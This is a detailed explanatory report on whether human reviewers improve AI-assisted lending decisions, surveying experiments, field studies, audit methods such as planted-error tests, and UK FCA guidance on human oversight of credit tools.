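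P(default | score and opinion) ≠ P(default | score)

If the officer's opinion depends only on the score, it adds no information to the score. The officer can only apply a different cut-off, which software could do without them. An officer may know that the tool's recent estimates have been too low, but this applies equally to everyone with the same score, so the bank should use it to correct the tool.

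Also seeing the data that the tool used helps the officer somewhat, because they may notice a mistyped salary. If the data is correct, the officer can improve the decision only by weighing the data better than the tool does, which is hard when the tool's model was fitted to thousands of loans. Facts from outside the tool's data are more likely to help. Some of these facts are what researchers call soft information, which an officer learns from sources such as conversations with the borrower. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a field study of small-business lending, finds that the value of soft information depends partly on how the bank evaluates its officers.

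### Experiments with explanations

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested several ways of presenting a credit score. They recruited 732 members of the public online, and each person estimated the chance of default for 40 real loans from the US company Lending Club. Accuracy earned them a bonus. Each estimate received a score of:

1 − (estimate − outcome)²

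The outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. An estimate of 20% therefore scores 0.96 if the borrower repays and 0.36 if the borrower defaults.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| Seven facts about the loan and applicant | 0.757 |
| The facts and the tool's estimate, then the real outcome after each answer | 0.779 |
| The facts and the tool's estimate | 0.802 |
| The facts first, then the tool's estimate after a first answer | 0.813 |
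| For comparison: the tool alone | 0.823 |

The tool and the participants used the same seven facts, so participants had no outside information to contribute, and they scored below the tool under every display. The differences are also less impressive than they look, because someone who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.806, given that 26% of the loans ended in default. That is slightly more than the people who simply saw the tool's estimate scored.

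Another group also saw an explanation listing the facts that had noticeably raised or lowered the estimate. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who saw the estimate alone. The explanation did lead participants to rely more on the tool when its estimates were better. But the same kind of explanation had the opposite effect in Green and Chen's parallel experiment on the pretrial release of criminal defendants, so a bank should not count on this benefit.

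Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared four styles of explanation. Their 288 participants each decided eight loan applications after a practice round. Some had no tool, some saw a prediction with its confidence and the tool's overall accuracy, and the rest also got one of these explanations:

- three similar applicants and the tool's predictions for them
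- a chart of how much each fact counted for or against the applicant
- an if-then rule that led to the prediction
- three altered versions of the application, as examples of what would have changed the result

Researchers have studied the chart style most, and Cau and Spano expected it to work best, but it did not improve accuracy. The altered applications improved accuracy, mainly because participants followed correct predictions more often, even though they found this style harder to understand. This style resembles the explanation that the Court of Justice suggested for refused applicants in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, so a bank might be able to give the customer and the officer the same explanation.

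Explanations can also increase reliance on wrong advice, since a wrong prediction can have reasons that sound sensible. Cau and Spano cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues on predicting people's incomes, in which charts of this kind tended to make participants follow the tool more when it was wrong. In a stock-trading experiment by Cau and other colleagues, participants relied too much on wrong but confident predictions, and more so when the explanation was a set of similar examples than when it was a chart or a rule.

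Users' impressions are a bad guide to whether an explanation works. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found that interactive explanations increased people's engagement and confidence in a simulated loan approval. But Green and Chen found that more confident participants did not make better predictions in any group, and made worse ones under two of the loan displays. A vendor that shows loan officers trust its interface more has therefore not shown that they make fewer mistakes with it.

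An explanation may be more useful before the work starts. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which domain experts made predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI system. Experts who first received an explanation of the system's general logic judged their own ability more accurately and delegated more often and more effectively, mainly when they learned that the system's logic differed from their own. The experts chose whether to delegate and did not review finished outputs, so the result supports explaining tool A in training more than adding a chart to each case.

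All of these experiments used tools that produce a prediction, whereas tool B writes a memo with several pages of fluent argument, which is in effect one long explanation. It is reasonable to fear that the memo persuades analysts more than a bar chart would, but nobody can calculate how much more from experiments with charts.

### Domain knowledge and confidence displays

An alternative is to teach reviewers more about lending rather than about the tool. Dikmen and Burns (2022), in *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI*, tested this in a simulation of peer-to-peer lending, where individuals lend to each other through a website. Non-experts chose investments with the help of an AI assistant, and some also had access to knowledge that expert decision-makers had identified as relevant. Those participants relied less on the assistant when it was wrong, and trusted it less,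 but their overall investment results were no better.

Dikmen's thesis, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes a very similar experiment with 60 participants. Some saw the expert knowledge on a separate display, some received it through the assistant, and some went without it. Both accounts report that domain knowledge made people less reliant on wrong advice, but only the thesis reports that it also improved task performance. The two accounts can both be right if, for instance, people who become more sceptical also reject some good advice.

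The simplest way for a bank to apply this idea is to put a short note beside the score. An officer assessing a seasonal worker might read that hotel staff in the region often earn most of their income between May and September. Experienced officers will already know this, so the note probably helps new staff more.

A confidence display can direct a reviewer's attention to the wrong cases. In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, high confidence made participants follow the tool more and find the task easier. But the researchers had chosen the eight applications so that the tool was wrong on two of the four high-confidence predictions and only one of the four low-confidence ones. Participants who relied on the display were therefore less careful with the applications that most needed checking.

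That was an artificial selection, and a well-designed display would do better in ordinary use. The confidence numbers in the experiment also had a more general fault because they did not show how likely a prediction was to be right. Some were as low as 9%, although a coin toss would predict approval or refusal correctly half the time. If tool A's screen displays a confidence level, the bank should first check that predictions marked 80% are right about 80% of the time, and tell officers what the number means.

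Stating a tool's overall accuracy may, by itself, have little effect on how much reviewers rely on it. Cau and Spano cite a loan experiment by He and colleagues in which stated accuracy had no significant effect on reliance, though it did in studies of other tasks. The 7% error rate in tool B's limits record is therefore more useful for deciding when to escalate or suspend than as a warning on every memo.

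Reviewers need motivation as well as information. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) reports that when stakes were high, people used AI advice more appropriately and rejected wrong advice more often, whether or not they saw an explanation. A bank that redesigns its screens but rewards officers only for speed may be neglecting motivation, the more important problem.

### Judging before seeing the output

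Green and Chen compared several displays and got the best results from the one that asked people to judge before seeing the estimate. The improvement over simply showing the estimate was statistically significant but small, from 0.802 to 0.813.

Part of the gain came from learning. Participants who judged first scored 0.799 on average before they saw the tool's estimate for a loan, compared with 0.757 for people who never saw the tool. Their first answers improved sharply after the first loan, which suggests that they learned from the tool's estimates what a realistic answer looked like. A loan officer who has used tool A for two years has presumably learned that already and might gain less.

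Judging first did not make participants good at assessing the tool either. Those who saw it perform better on their 40 loans tended to rate it as *less* accurate. On average, their performance came closer to the tool's, but they did not learn when to doubt it, which a bank's reviewer needs to know.

In the same experiment, participants who found out after each answer whether the borrower had repaid did poorly, scoring only 0.779. After the first loan, they were 2.8 times as likely to answer 0%, apparently because seeing all-or-nothing outcomes led them to make all-or-nothing estimates. A bank that trains officers on past cases should therefore show them groups of similar loans, such as 50 borrowers with an estimated default risk of 10%, of whom five defaulted.

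An officer using tool A can easily judge first, because the software can hide the score until the officer has looked at the payslips and entered a provisional view. With tool B, an analyst who writes a full memo before reading the tool's memo saves no time. As a compromise, the analyst could spend ten minutes with the accounts and write down a provisional recommendation and the two biggest risks before reading the tool's memo. The furniture maker's analyst would probably write down the lost customer, and would then notice that the tool's memo does not mention it.

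## Does human review improve financial decisions?

Reviewers can improve on a tool's decisions, mainly when they have relevant information that the tool lacks. When they have only the same data as the tool, they usually do no better than the tool alone, and often do worse.

Studies of human review make different comparisons, which are easy to confuse. If loan officers make better decisions with a consumer loan score than without it, the bank has a reason to use the score. But that does not show that the officers improve on the score. To test that, researchers have to compare the decisions officers make with the score to decisions based on the score alone.

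### Reviewers and discriminatory advice

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct an AI system that discriminates (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). They recruited 1,411 people in Germany and Italy, about half from banking and half from human resources.

The researchers had already asked 528 members of the public to play the applicants. In the lending version, each applicant borrowed 100 units of an experimental currency, worth €4.30, which then tripled. Applicants could repay any amount up to 300 units, and on average repaid 108. Each banking professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to. The professionals saw the applicants' age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned more if their borrowers repaid more.

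About a third of the professionals decided alone, and the others saw grades from one of two AI models. The "generic" model used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" model used neither gender nor nationality. The team's conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, adds that the researchers warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

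Despite the warning, participants followed the generic model as often as the fair one. They followed neither closely. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. But this small influence still made participants who used the generic model less likely to pick Italians.

The two publications differ on how AI affected gender bias. Without AI, participants as a whole favoured women. According to the conference paper, the generic model turned this into a bias against women, but according to the detailed results in the full report, participants still favoured women, only less strongly. In both accounts, the fair model reduced gender bias, but participants still overrode the model, partly to suit their own preferences, such as favouring applicants of their own nationality.

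These results combine lending with hiring. Bankers who decided without AI showed no clear preference by gender or nationality, so the experiment is weaker evidence about bias among lenders than the combined figures suggest.

The researchers also compared what the bankers earned with what they would have earned by following the AI.

| Advice the bankers saw | Average repayment on 100 units lent | Repayment if they had followed the advice |
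|---|---|---|
| None | 109.1 | – |
| Generic model | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Fair model | 107.2 | 114.9 |

With or without advice, the bankers did about as well as random selection would have. The AI's advantage is probably exaggerated, because the researchers trained the models on the same 528 applicants and had no separate group to test them on. Still, participants seem to have relied on the AI too little to benefit from its accuracy, but enough to adopt some of its discrimination.

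Thirteen participants joined follow-up interviews and workshops. They generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A bank that expects its reviewers to catch discrimination should therefore tell them so explicitly.

### What loan officers add in practice

The most detailed recent field evidence comes from a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a working paper from December 2025, describes the company's system, which resembles tool B, the invented bank's memo writer. The system analyses more than 20,000 variables, using language models where useful, and produces a due-diligence report that recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes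 the decision.

The company let its AI decide alone from 2021 to mid-2023. After regulators capped interest rates, the AI could no longer charge risky borrowers more, and it rejected so many of them that the business could not grow. The company therefore brought officers back.

The researchers examined about 18,500 loans that officers approved in 2024. For each, they compared the profit on the officer's terms with an estimate of the profit on the AI's terms. The officer's terms did better in 52% of cases, and the median difference was almost exactly zero. On average, however, the officers' terms earned less than the AI's by about 0.5% of the amount lent, because the officers' worst decisions lost far more than their best ones gained.

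Some circumstances went with better or worse decisions. The table converts the paper's estimates into percentage points of the amount lent.

| Circumstance | Officer's contribution compared with other loans |
|---|---|
| Officer noted that the borrower's family would help | +0.9 |
| Officer noted an explanation for a lawsuit | +0.6 |
| Officer approved the loan in the half hour before dinner | −0.4 |
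| Officer approved the loan in the last working hour on Friday | −0.6 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same place | −1.1 |
| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1.4 |

The officers who recorded family support or explained a lawsuit had information that the AI probably lacked. One wrote, for example, that a borrower was the plaintiff in a pending case. A shared home town could also give an officer useful information, but the lower profits suggest that favouritism outweighed it. These findings are all correlations, since the company did not randomly assign loans to officers for the study.

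The comparison with the AI has a more serious weakness. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of these loans, but the researchers still estimated what they would have earned at the AI's suggested amount and interest rate. They also had no data on loans that officers refused. The −0.5% therefore mostly measures how well officers set loan terms, and is much weaker evidence of whether they were right to lend.

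In July 2024, the company began explicitly counting defaults when it evaluated officers. After that, soft information improved officers' decisions more, and favouritism generally did less harm. But complex cases and tiredness did more harm, perhaps because the new policy made the work more demanding. A bank that makes its reviewers more accountable may therefore need to give them fewer cases.

Another field experiment had a more encouraging result. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) studied loan evaluators who worked with a highly accurate algorithm. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu said that people and the algorithm together outperformed either alone. The gains came from a few cases where evaluators corrected real errors, while too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse.

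The researchers varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind a recommendation. When evaluators saw these factors, they disagreed with recommendations about as often, but their overrides were more accurate because they could spot recommendations whose stated reasons contradicted each other. According to Lu, the collaboration reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing bad loans. The interview includes no figures for these effects.

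Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a related field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, describes what appears to be the same experiment and reports that this combination led to fewer defaults than machine-only decisions, and to smaller gender gaps.

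Explanations did not improve accuracy in Green and Chen's experiment with members of the public, who saw the same seven facts as the tool. The results may differ because an explanation helps mainly when the reviewer has other information to check it against. For example, if a chart shows that low income reduced an applicant's score from tool A, an officer with the payslips can check whether the income figure is right.

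### More discretion for lenders

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested what happens when lenders get more freedom to depart from a model. The 428 lenders were suppliers that let business customers pay later. They used a neural network from Credit2B to help set each customer's credit line. At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders got a slider on their screens to raise or lower the recommended credit line. None of the lenders knew they were in an experiment.

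Lenders with the slider began to deviate more from the model. They moved credit from some customers to others without lending more in total. Over the following two months, late payments fell by 13% more in their portfolios than in those of the other lenders.

This improvement came mainly from private companies without social media accounts. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private ones with accounts. Suppliers deal with their customers often, so they may know things about an obscure company that aren't in any database. Once a company has published enough about itself, the model may already have most of the supplier's information.

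Discretion was associated with worse payment when several lenders competed for the same customer. But lenders with the slider had a 68% larger increase in total orders, so they may have accepted riskier customers on purpose to win sales. Those decisions would look like mistakes if judged only by payment records.

Lenders without the slider could also depart from the model to some extent, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. Two months is too short to observe most serious losses, and trade credit differs from bank loans. Costello served on Credit2B's advisory board. Still, random assignment makes the experiment stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Zhejiang data.

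### People against software

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared human underwriters with software that decided by itself. A large US car lender introduced automated underwriting in 2013 and randomly sent half of its applications to the software and half to people (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021, slides on an earlier version of the paper). About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans.

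Loans made by people earned a profit of 26.4%, and loans made by the software earned 2.7 percentage points more. The software's loans were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, which implies a default rate of roughly 22%, compared with 23.5% for loans made by people. But the software charged an interest rate 0.44 percentage points higher, so part of the extra profit came from borrowers paying more.

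The abstract of the published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that underwriters and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk car loans. Underwriters did much worse on riskier and more complex loans, while the software's performance stayed fairly stable. The gap was also larger just below a limit on loan size relative to the car's value, where underwriters had a reason to relax their standards to win business.

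Nobody in this experiment reviewed the software's output, and the underwriters might have done better if they had seen it. The results still show the risk to a lender of letting underwriters override a good model.

Liu compared loan officers with a machine-learning model, using more than 30,000 loans that a Chinese small-business lender made between 2011 and 2015. The officers could phone people for extra information. According to the summary in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, the model still outperformed the officers, partly because they used fewer pieces of data and gave too much weight to the most noticeable ones.

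Banks often send difficult cases to a person, and these studies suggest they should first ask why a case is difficult. If a furniture maker's accounts look normal but its biggest customer has just closed, an analyst who knows about the closure can help. If an applicant has five existing loans, all of them in the data, the difficulty is in combining many figures, which software tends to do better than people. A loan officer could still help by finding out why the applicant took out the fifth loan.

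### Scores that change how committees work

A score can also make people work harder. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) reports a randomised trial with a bank whose credit committees used soft information to assess small businesses. When the committees had credit scores, they got more done, needed less involvement from managers and made more profitable lending decisions. The earlier version, *The Incentive Effect of IT* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2013), reports that the scores increased the committees' effort and output on applications that were hard to evaluate.

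Committee members also put in more effort when they did not yet have the score but expected to receive it later. They could not yet have learned anything from it, so the prospect of receiving it must have changed their incentives. They may have wanted to avoid an assessment that looked careless compared with the score. Innovations for Poverty Action (2014), a research organisation, concludes that banks may need better incentives for employees who hold useful information.

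The trial compared committees with and without scores, so it does not show whether the bank needed the committees. But it suggests another benefit of having the invented bank's analysts assess a company before they open tool B's memo. An analyst who knows that a colleague will compare the assessment with the memo may read the accounts more carefully.

### Evidence from other fields

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, combines 370 measurements of performance from 106 experiments on many kinds of task. For each experiment, it compares people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

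On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. They did better than people alone, but adding people often failed to improve on the AI's results. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI to begin with, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

The losses occurred mostly in tasks where people chose between given options, which are similar to most loan decisions. Results were more promising when people created something, such as text, but few of the experiments tested this. Tool B involves both kinds of work, so an analyst may improve the memo's text and still make the recommendation worse.

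The meta-analysis covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so it includes little about language models and nothing about current ones. Results also varied a lot between experiments, which the average doesn't show. The meta-analysis is good evidence that people and AI don't always do best together, but it can't be used to predict the result for one bank.

An experiment in medicine helps explain when human reviewers improve decisions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), professional radiologists did not perform better on average when they saw AI predictions, but they did when they were given contextual information. This fits the lending evidence, although a radiologist's contextual information is very different from a conversation with a borrower.

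### How often a reviewer has to be right

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 950 of them right. A reviewer reverses 50. Each reversal either corrects an error or creates one, so the number of correct decisions changes by:

correct reversals − wrong reversals

If both kinds of error matter equally, review helps only if more than half of the reversals are correct. If a tool is right in 95% of 1,000 cases and a reviewer reverses 50 of its decisions at random, the reviewer would correct two or three errors and create 47 or 48 new ones, lowering accuracy to about 90.5%. To break even, the reviewer would have to correct 25 errors, ten times as many as expected by chance.

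The more accurate a tool is, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on its decisions. If a tool made ten errors in 1,000 decisions, a reviewer who reversed 50 decisions would introduce 40 new errors even if they corrected all ten original ones. Excessive disagreement can therefore cancel out the benefit of some very good corrections, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

In lending, the two kinds of error do not cost the same. Using the illustrative costs from the approval-threshold calculation, suppose a bad loan costs the bank 40% of the amount and a wrongly refused good loan costs it 2%. If q is the share of overridden borrowers who would have defaulted, refusing loans that the tool would grant saves the bank money when:

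q × 40% > (1 − q) × 2%

If an officer refuses loans that the tool would grant, the bank saves money as long as more than about 4.8% of those applicants, or one in 21, would have defaulted. The officer could therefore wrongly refuse nearly 20 good applicants for every bad one and still save the bank money. If the officer grants loans that the tool would refuse, the bank gains only if more than 20 in 21 of those borrowers repay.

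A bank that judges reviewers only by its own profit will therefore tolerate many wrongful refusals. Profit is a poor measure of whether review protects applicants, which is the purpose of the AI Act's oversight rules. Lu similarly recommends in the ASU News interview that lenders look at how each type of error changes, as well as at overall accuracy.

Useful review depends on more than information. In the Zhejiang data, complexity and fatigue accounted for 38% of the differences in officers' contributions that the researchers could explain, personal ties and pressure to meet targets for 14%, and soft information for 10%. These shares depend on what the researchers could measure, but they suggest that a bank could gain as much from reducing officers' workload as from giving them better information.

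### Can oversight make a bad tool look acceptable?

Ben Green, who ran the loan experiments with Chen, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee algorithms in government. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, so the policies give a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms.

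Oversight can also shift blame for a faulty algorithm from the agency that chose it and the company that sold it to the employee who made the final decision, even though that employee had little chance of noticing the fault. The invented bank could likewise blame its loan officers if tool A scored seasonal workers too low, although no single officer could have noticed the pattern.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that people can oversee it in the proposed way. The public could then review the plan before the agency adopted the algorithm. His article is about government, and banks do not normally ask the public to approve their credit scores, but the requirement for evidence applies just as well to banks.

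An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine cites a case where human oversight worked, in which UK child welfare experts corrected an algorithm's mistakes. But it also describes a new experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. It therefore calls for the AI Act to require tests of human oversight.

Walter (2023) makes a similar proposal in a policy brief for ZEW, a German economic research institute. Walter argues that nobody should rely on oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or increases it. Walter accepts much of Green's evidence but would keep oversight where it works. The AI Act as adopted is less strict, since Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

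Defenders of the Act can also reply that oversight is only one of several safeguards, because the provider of a high-risk credit score keeps its other duties no matter who reviews the output. This weakens Green's objection for tool A, at least once those duties apply. The objection is stronger for tool B, because the bank can more easily treat the credit committee's approval as a substitute for testing the memos.

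Another reply is that review can be worthwhile even if it does not improve accuracy on average. An applicant who thinks the bank has made a mistake can explain it to a person and get an answer. This kind of review is also more likely to improve the decision, because the applicant may bring information that the tool lacked, such as statements from an old bank account. Green's critique is most convincing about officers who approve every score with no information of their own, and much less so about reviews that applicants request.

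### What laboratory tasks leave out

Laboratory experiments leave out much of a loan officer's job so that researchers can control what participants see and measure whether their decisions are right. Members of the public who assess loans online don't meet the borrower or risk losing a promotion over a bad decision.

The Joint Research Centre study avoids one of these problems by using real professionals, but the bankers earned an average of €4.40 and could not question applicants. The borrowers had no contract and could legally keep all the money, so the bankers were predicting how generous a stranger would be rather than whether someone could repay a bank loan.

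The professionals in that experiment believed they were better than AI at judging "soft" qualities, such as how someone does in an interview. The experiment could not test this belief because the researchers had already reduced each interview to a score based on a questionnaire. The results showed that professional experience alone did not help them weigh six facts better than the AI.

Accountability might make real reviewers better or worse. One of the experiments on explanations found that people reject wrong advice more often when the stakes are high. But accountability could also discourage officers from overriding the tool, because they would have to explain a mistaken override personally but could blame the score if they had followed it.

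AI tools also tend to make errors more often in experiments than in actual use. In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, the tool was wrong in three of eight cases. If a tool is wrong in 2% of cases, an officer may approve 50 sound recommendations before seeing a bad one, and their attention can easily slip. A reviewer who catches half the errors in a short experiment may catch fewer after six months of the same work.

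Field studies avoid many of these problems, but lenders rarely learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. None of the field experiments described here isolates the effect of reviewing a memo written by a language model. The study of the Zhejiang system comes closest, but the researchers measured the value of the officers' decisions and did not test how closely the officers had read the reports.

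## How can a firm show that its reviewers exercise judgement?

A signature shows that an officer approved a decision, but not that they thought about it. To find out whether they did, an auditor or supervisor can examine records of the officer's work and test whether the officer notices errors.

### Why an override rate says little

The override rate is the share of recommendations that a reviewer departs from. It is the easiest measure to calculate, because software can count overrides without anyone rereading a file. Suppose two loan officers, Anna and Marek, each review 1,000 recommendations from tool A, the consumer loan score. In each batch, 30 recommendations are wrong, and each officer overrides 20.

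| | Anna | Marek |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Errors caught | 18 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Sound recommendations overridden | 2 | 18 |
| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 986 | 954 |

The tool alone would get 970 right. Anna's review improves on that, but Marek's makes the results worse. Someone who overrode 20 recommendations at random would catch at least two errors about one time in eight, so Marek's two catches are weak evidence of skill.

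If the bank set a minimum override rate of 2%, both officers would meet it. An officer short of the target at the end of the month would also have a reason to reverse sound recommendations. A fall in the rate is just as hard to interpret, because the tool may have improved or the officers may have stopped reading.

An override rate of zero can show that an officer is missing errors, if the bank knows roughly how often the tool is wrong. If the tool is wrong 3% of the time, the chance that 100 cases contain no errors is about one in 20. Over 1,000 cases that chance is practically nil, so an officer who overrides nothing has almost certainly missed some.

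### What an auditor can learn from records

The logs that the AI Act will require may show only when an officer opened a result and when they decided. A bank that wants evidence of judgement should also record which documents the officer opened, which version of the score they saw and what they changed.

Time per case is most useful when the auditor compares it with the work each case requires. If an officer spends about 90 seconds on every application, whether the file has six pages or sixty, they are probably not reading the long ones. But a long time doesn't prove that they read the file, because if the bank set a minimum of five minutes, officers could meet it by leaving the file open.

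Workload shows whether reviewers had enough time to review carefully. A credit committee that approves 30 of tool B's memos in a one-hour meeting has two minutes for each company. The auditor should look at the busiest days as well as the average, since the loan officers in Zhejiang made worse decisions just before dinner and late on Fridays.

An auditor can easily check an officer's reasons for overriding the tool if they mention facts. "Employer confirmed a permanent contract on 3 November" refers to a document that the auditor can find and to information the tool may not have had, while "Strong applicant", pasted into 40 files, refers to neither. An officer who never disagrees with the tool records no reasons for overrides, so the auditor also needs to sample cases in which officers accepted its recommendation.

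A firm can get evidence about these cases by hiding the score until the officer has entered a provisional view. Suppose an officer's provisional view differs from tool A's recommendation in 60 cases, and the officer then adopts the recommendation in 58 of them. The officer may have learned that the tool is usually right, or may simply be deferring to it. The auditor can reread those 58 files to see whether the officer had a good reason to switch.

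Later outcomes can show whether overrides were sound, but they arrive slowly and only for loans that the bank granted. For refused consumer loans, the reviews that applicants request provide some of the missing evidence. If second officers reverse 30 of 100 contested refusals because of information already in the file, the first officers were missing relevant facts. The bank should not apply the 30% to all refusals, though, because applicants with a good case are more likely to contest a refusal.

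An auditor can also ask an experienced officer to reassess a random sample of accepted recommendations without seeing the score or the first decision. This is fairer than relying on complaints, but it finds few errors. If the tool is wrong in 3% of cases and officers catch 40% of its errors, a sample of 200 accepted recommendations will contain about four errors that they missed.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

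The bank can measure the detection rate directly by planting errors in test files and counting how many the officers catch. Airports do something similar with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage.

Suppose an officer catches 20 of 50 planted errors. The estimated detection rate is 40%, but another 50 errors would probably give a slightly different result. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

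(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed catch rate (0.4), n is the number of planted errors (50) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 28% to 54%, so the officer may catch anywhere from just over a quarter to just over half of errors.

This uncertainty affects the approval threshold. With the illustrative costs used earlier, review pays for itself on loans above about €13,300 if the detection rate is 40%, about €19,600 if it is 28%, and about €9,700 if it is 54%. If the officer caught 80 of 200 planted errors, the interval would narrow to about 33% to 47%.

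Small tests are also a poor way to rank staff. If one officer catches 20 of 50 errors and another catches 25, the gap may be due to chance, because two equally good officers would differ by at least that much about a third of the time.

The total can hide a weakness. The officer may have caught 18 of 25 wrong figures but only two of 25 omissions. Such an officer is good at comparing numbers with payslips but bad at noticing what is missing, which is a serious problem for anyone relying on tool E's summaries. The bank should therefore plant several kinds of error and report the results for each. It should also include files without errors, because an officer who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors.

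How often the errors appear also matters. If every fourth file contains one, officers will soon be looking for them, and the test will overstate how alert they are on a normal day. If the bank plants one error per 100 files, an officer needs to review 5,000 files to encounter 50 errors, which takes 125 working days at 40 files a day. Ten officers could review that many files in under three weeks, but each would see only about five planted errors, so the bank would learn how the team performs but little about any one officer.

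The bank must also make sure the tests never harm customers. It can use invented applicants or altered copies of closed files, and have the software withdraw each case before the decision takes effect. Staff should know that tests happen but not when. Internal audit is better suited to run the tests than the lending department, whose managers look bad if the officers fail.

Even a good test covers only the errors its designers thought of. An officer who catches every mistyped salary may still miss a kind of mistake that nobody at the bank has seen before.

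### The Financial Conduct Authority's practice examples

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has decided to rely on existing rules for AI instead of writing new ones. These rules include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Many firms have found it hard to work out what the rules mean for AI.

On 19 October 2026, the FCA responded with examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), a page it updated on 1 December. The examples come from its supervision, its discussions with firms and its AI Lab, where firms can try out AI systems. They cover three areas, according to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026): the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The law firm expects closer supervision, and advises firms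 to compare each AI use with the examples and be ready to prove how they meet the FCA's expectations.

The FCA also sees a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers, as O'Hanlon (2026) reported for insurers in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*. This matters for human review because a reviewer may accept a vendor's score on the strength of the vendor's own tests. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), written before the examples appeared, warned of enforcement against firms that cannot show how they test, validate or oversee a third party's model. A bank that runs its own planted-error tests would have some evidence of oversight that does not come from the vendor.

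The examples also apply to software that does not act by itself. Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone, quoted in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, says they highlight the need for controls where AI informs decisions with significant financial consequences for customers. Tool A informs such decisions, even though an officer makes them.

Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, an opinion piece on accountability, argues that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. TheCityUK, which represents UK financial services, had told the FCA that some of its members would value illustrative, non-binding scenarios, while others wanted clarification only for clearly defined problems backed by evidence.

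Unclear expectations matter more if the FCA enforces them. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* warn that the regulator is ready to act on failings it has detected at more than 200 firms. A bank cannot know in advance how many planted errors its officers must catch to satisfy the FCA, but it can choose a minimum, explain why that minimum suits the decisions at stake, and record what it did when officers fell short.

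### From doing the work to setting its limits

The FCA had already published a broader study of AI in retail finance, the Mills Review, in July 2026. Led by executive director Sheldon Mills, it describes a spectrum of five roles people can have when working with AI. The law firm TLT's summary, *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, explains them roughly as follows.

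| Role | Who does what |
|---|---|
| Operator | The person works and uses AI as a tool |
| Collaborator | The person and the AI plan and act together |
| Consultant | The AI compares options and recommends; the person gives guidance |
| Approver | The AI prepares the action; the person authorises it |
| Observer | The AI acts continuously within agreed limits; the person monitors it |

Further along this spectrum, people do fewer tasks themselves and spend more time setting boundaries, granting permissions and overseeing results. A loan officer who once worked out whether an applicant could afford a loan might first move to authorising the tool's answers. Later, the officer might let the tool grant loans of up to €5,000, except to applicants with short account histories, and require it to stop if defaults exceed 6%.

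The evidence of good judgement depends on the reviewer's role. An observer may never override a loan decision, so the override rate is meaningless. An auditor would look at who chose the €5,000 limit, what data they used and how quickly someone noticed when the tool got worse. The bank could test the last of these by feeding a gradual fault into a copy of its monitoring data and timing how long staff take to raise the alarm.

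According to Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), Mills argues that human review is a safeguard only if reviewers have the right information and can question the AI's output. Firms should decide where they need human approval, what the reviewer sees and how to record any challenge, depending on how risky an action is and whether they can reverse it.

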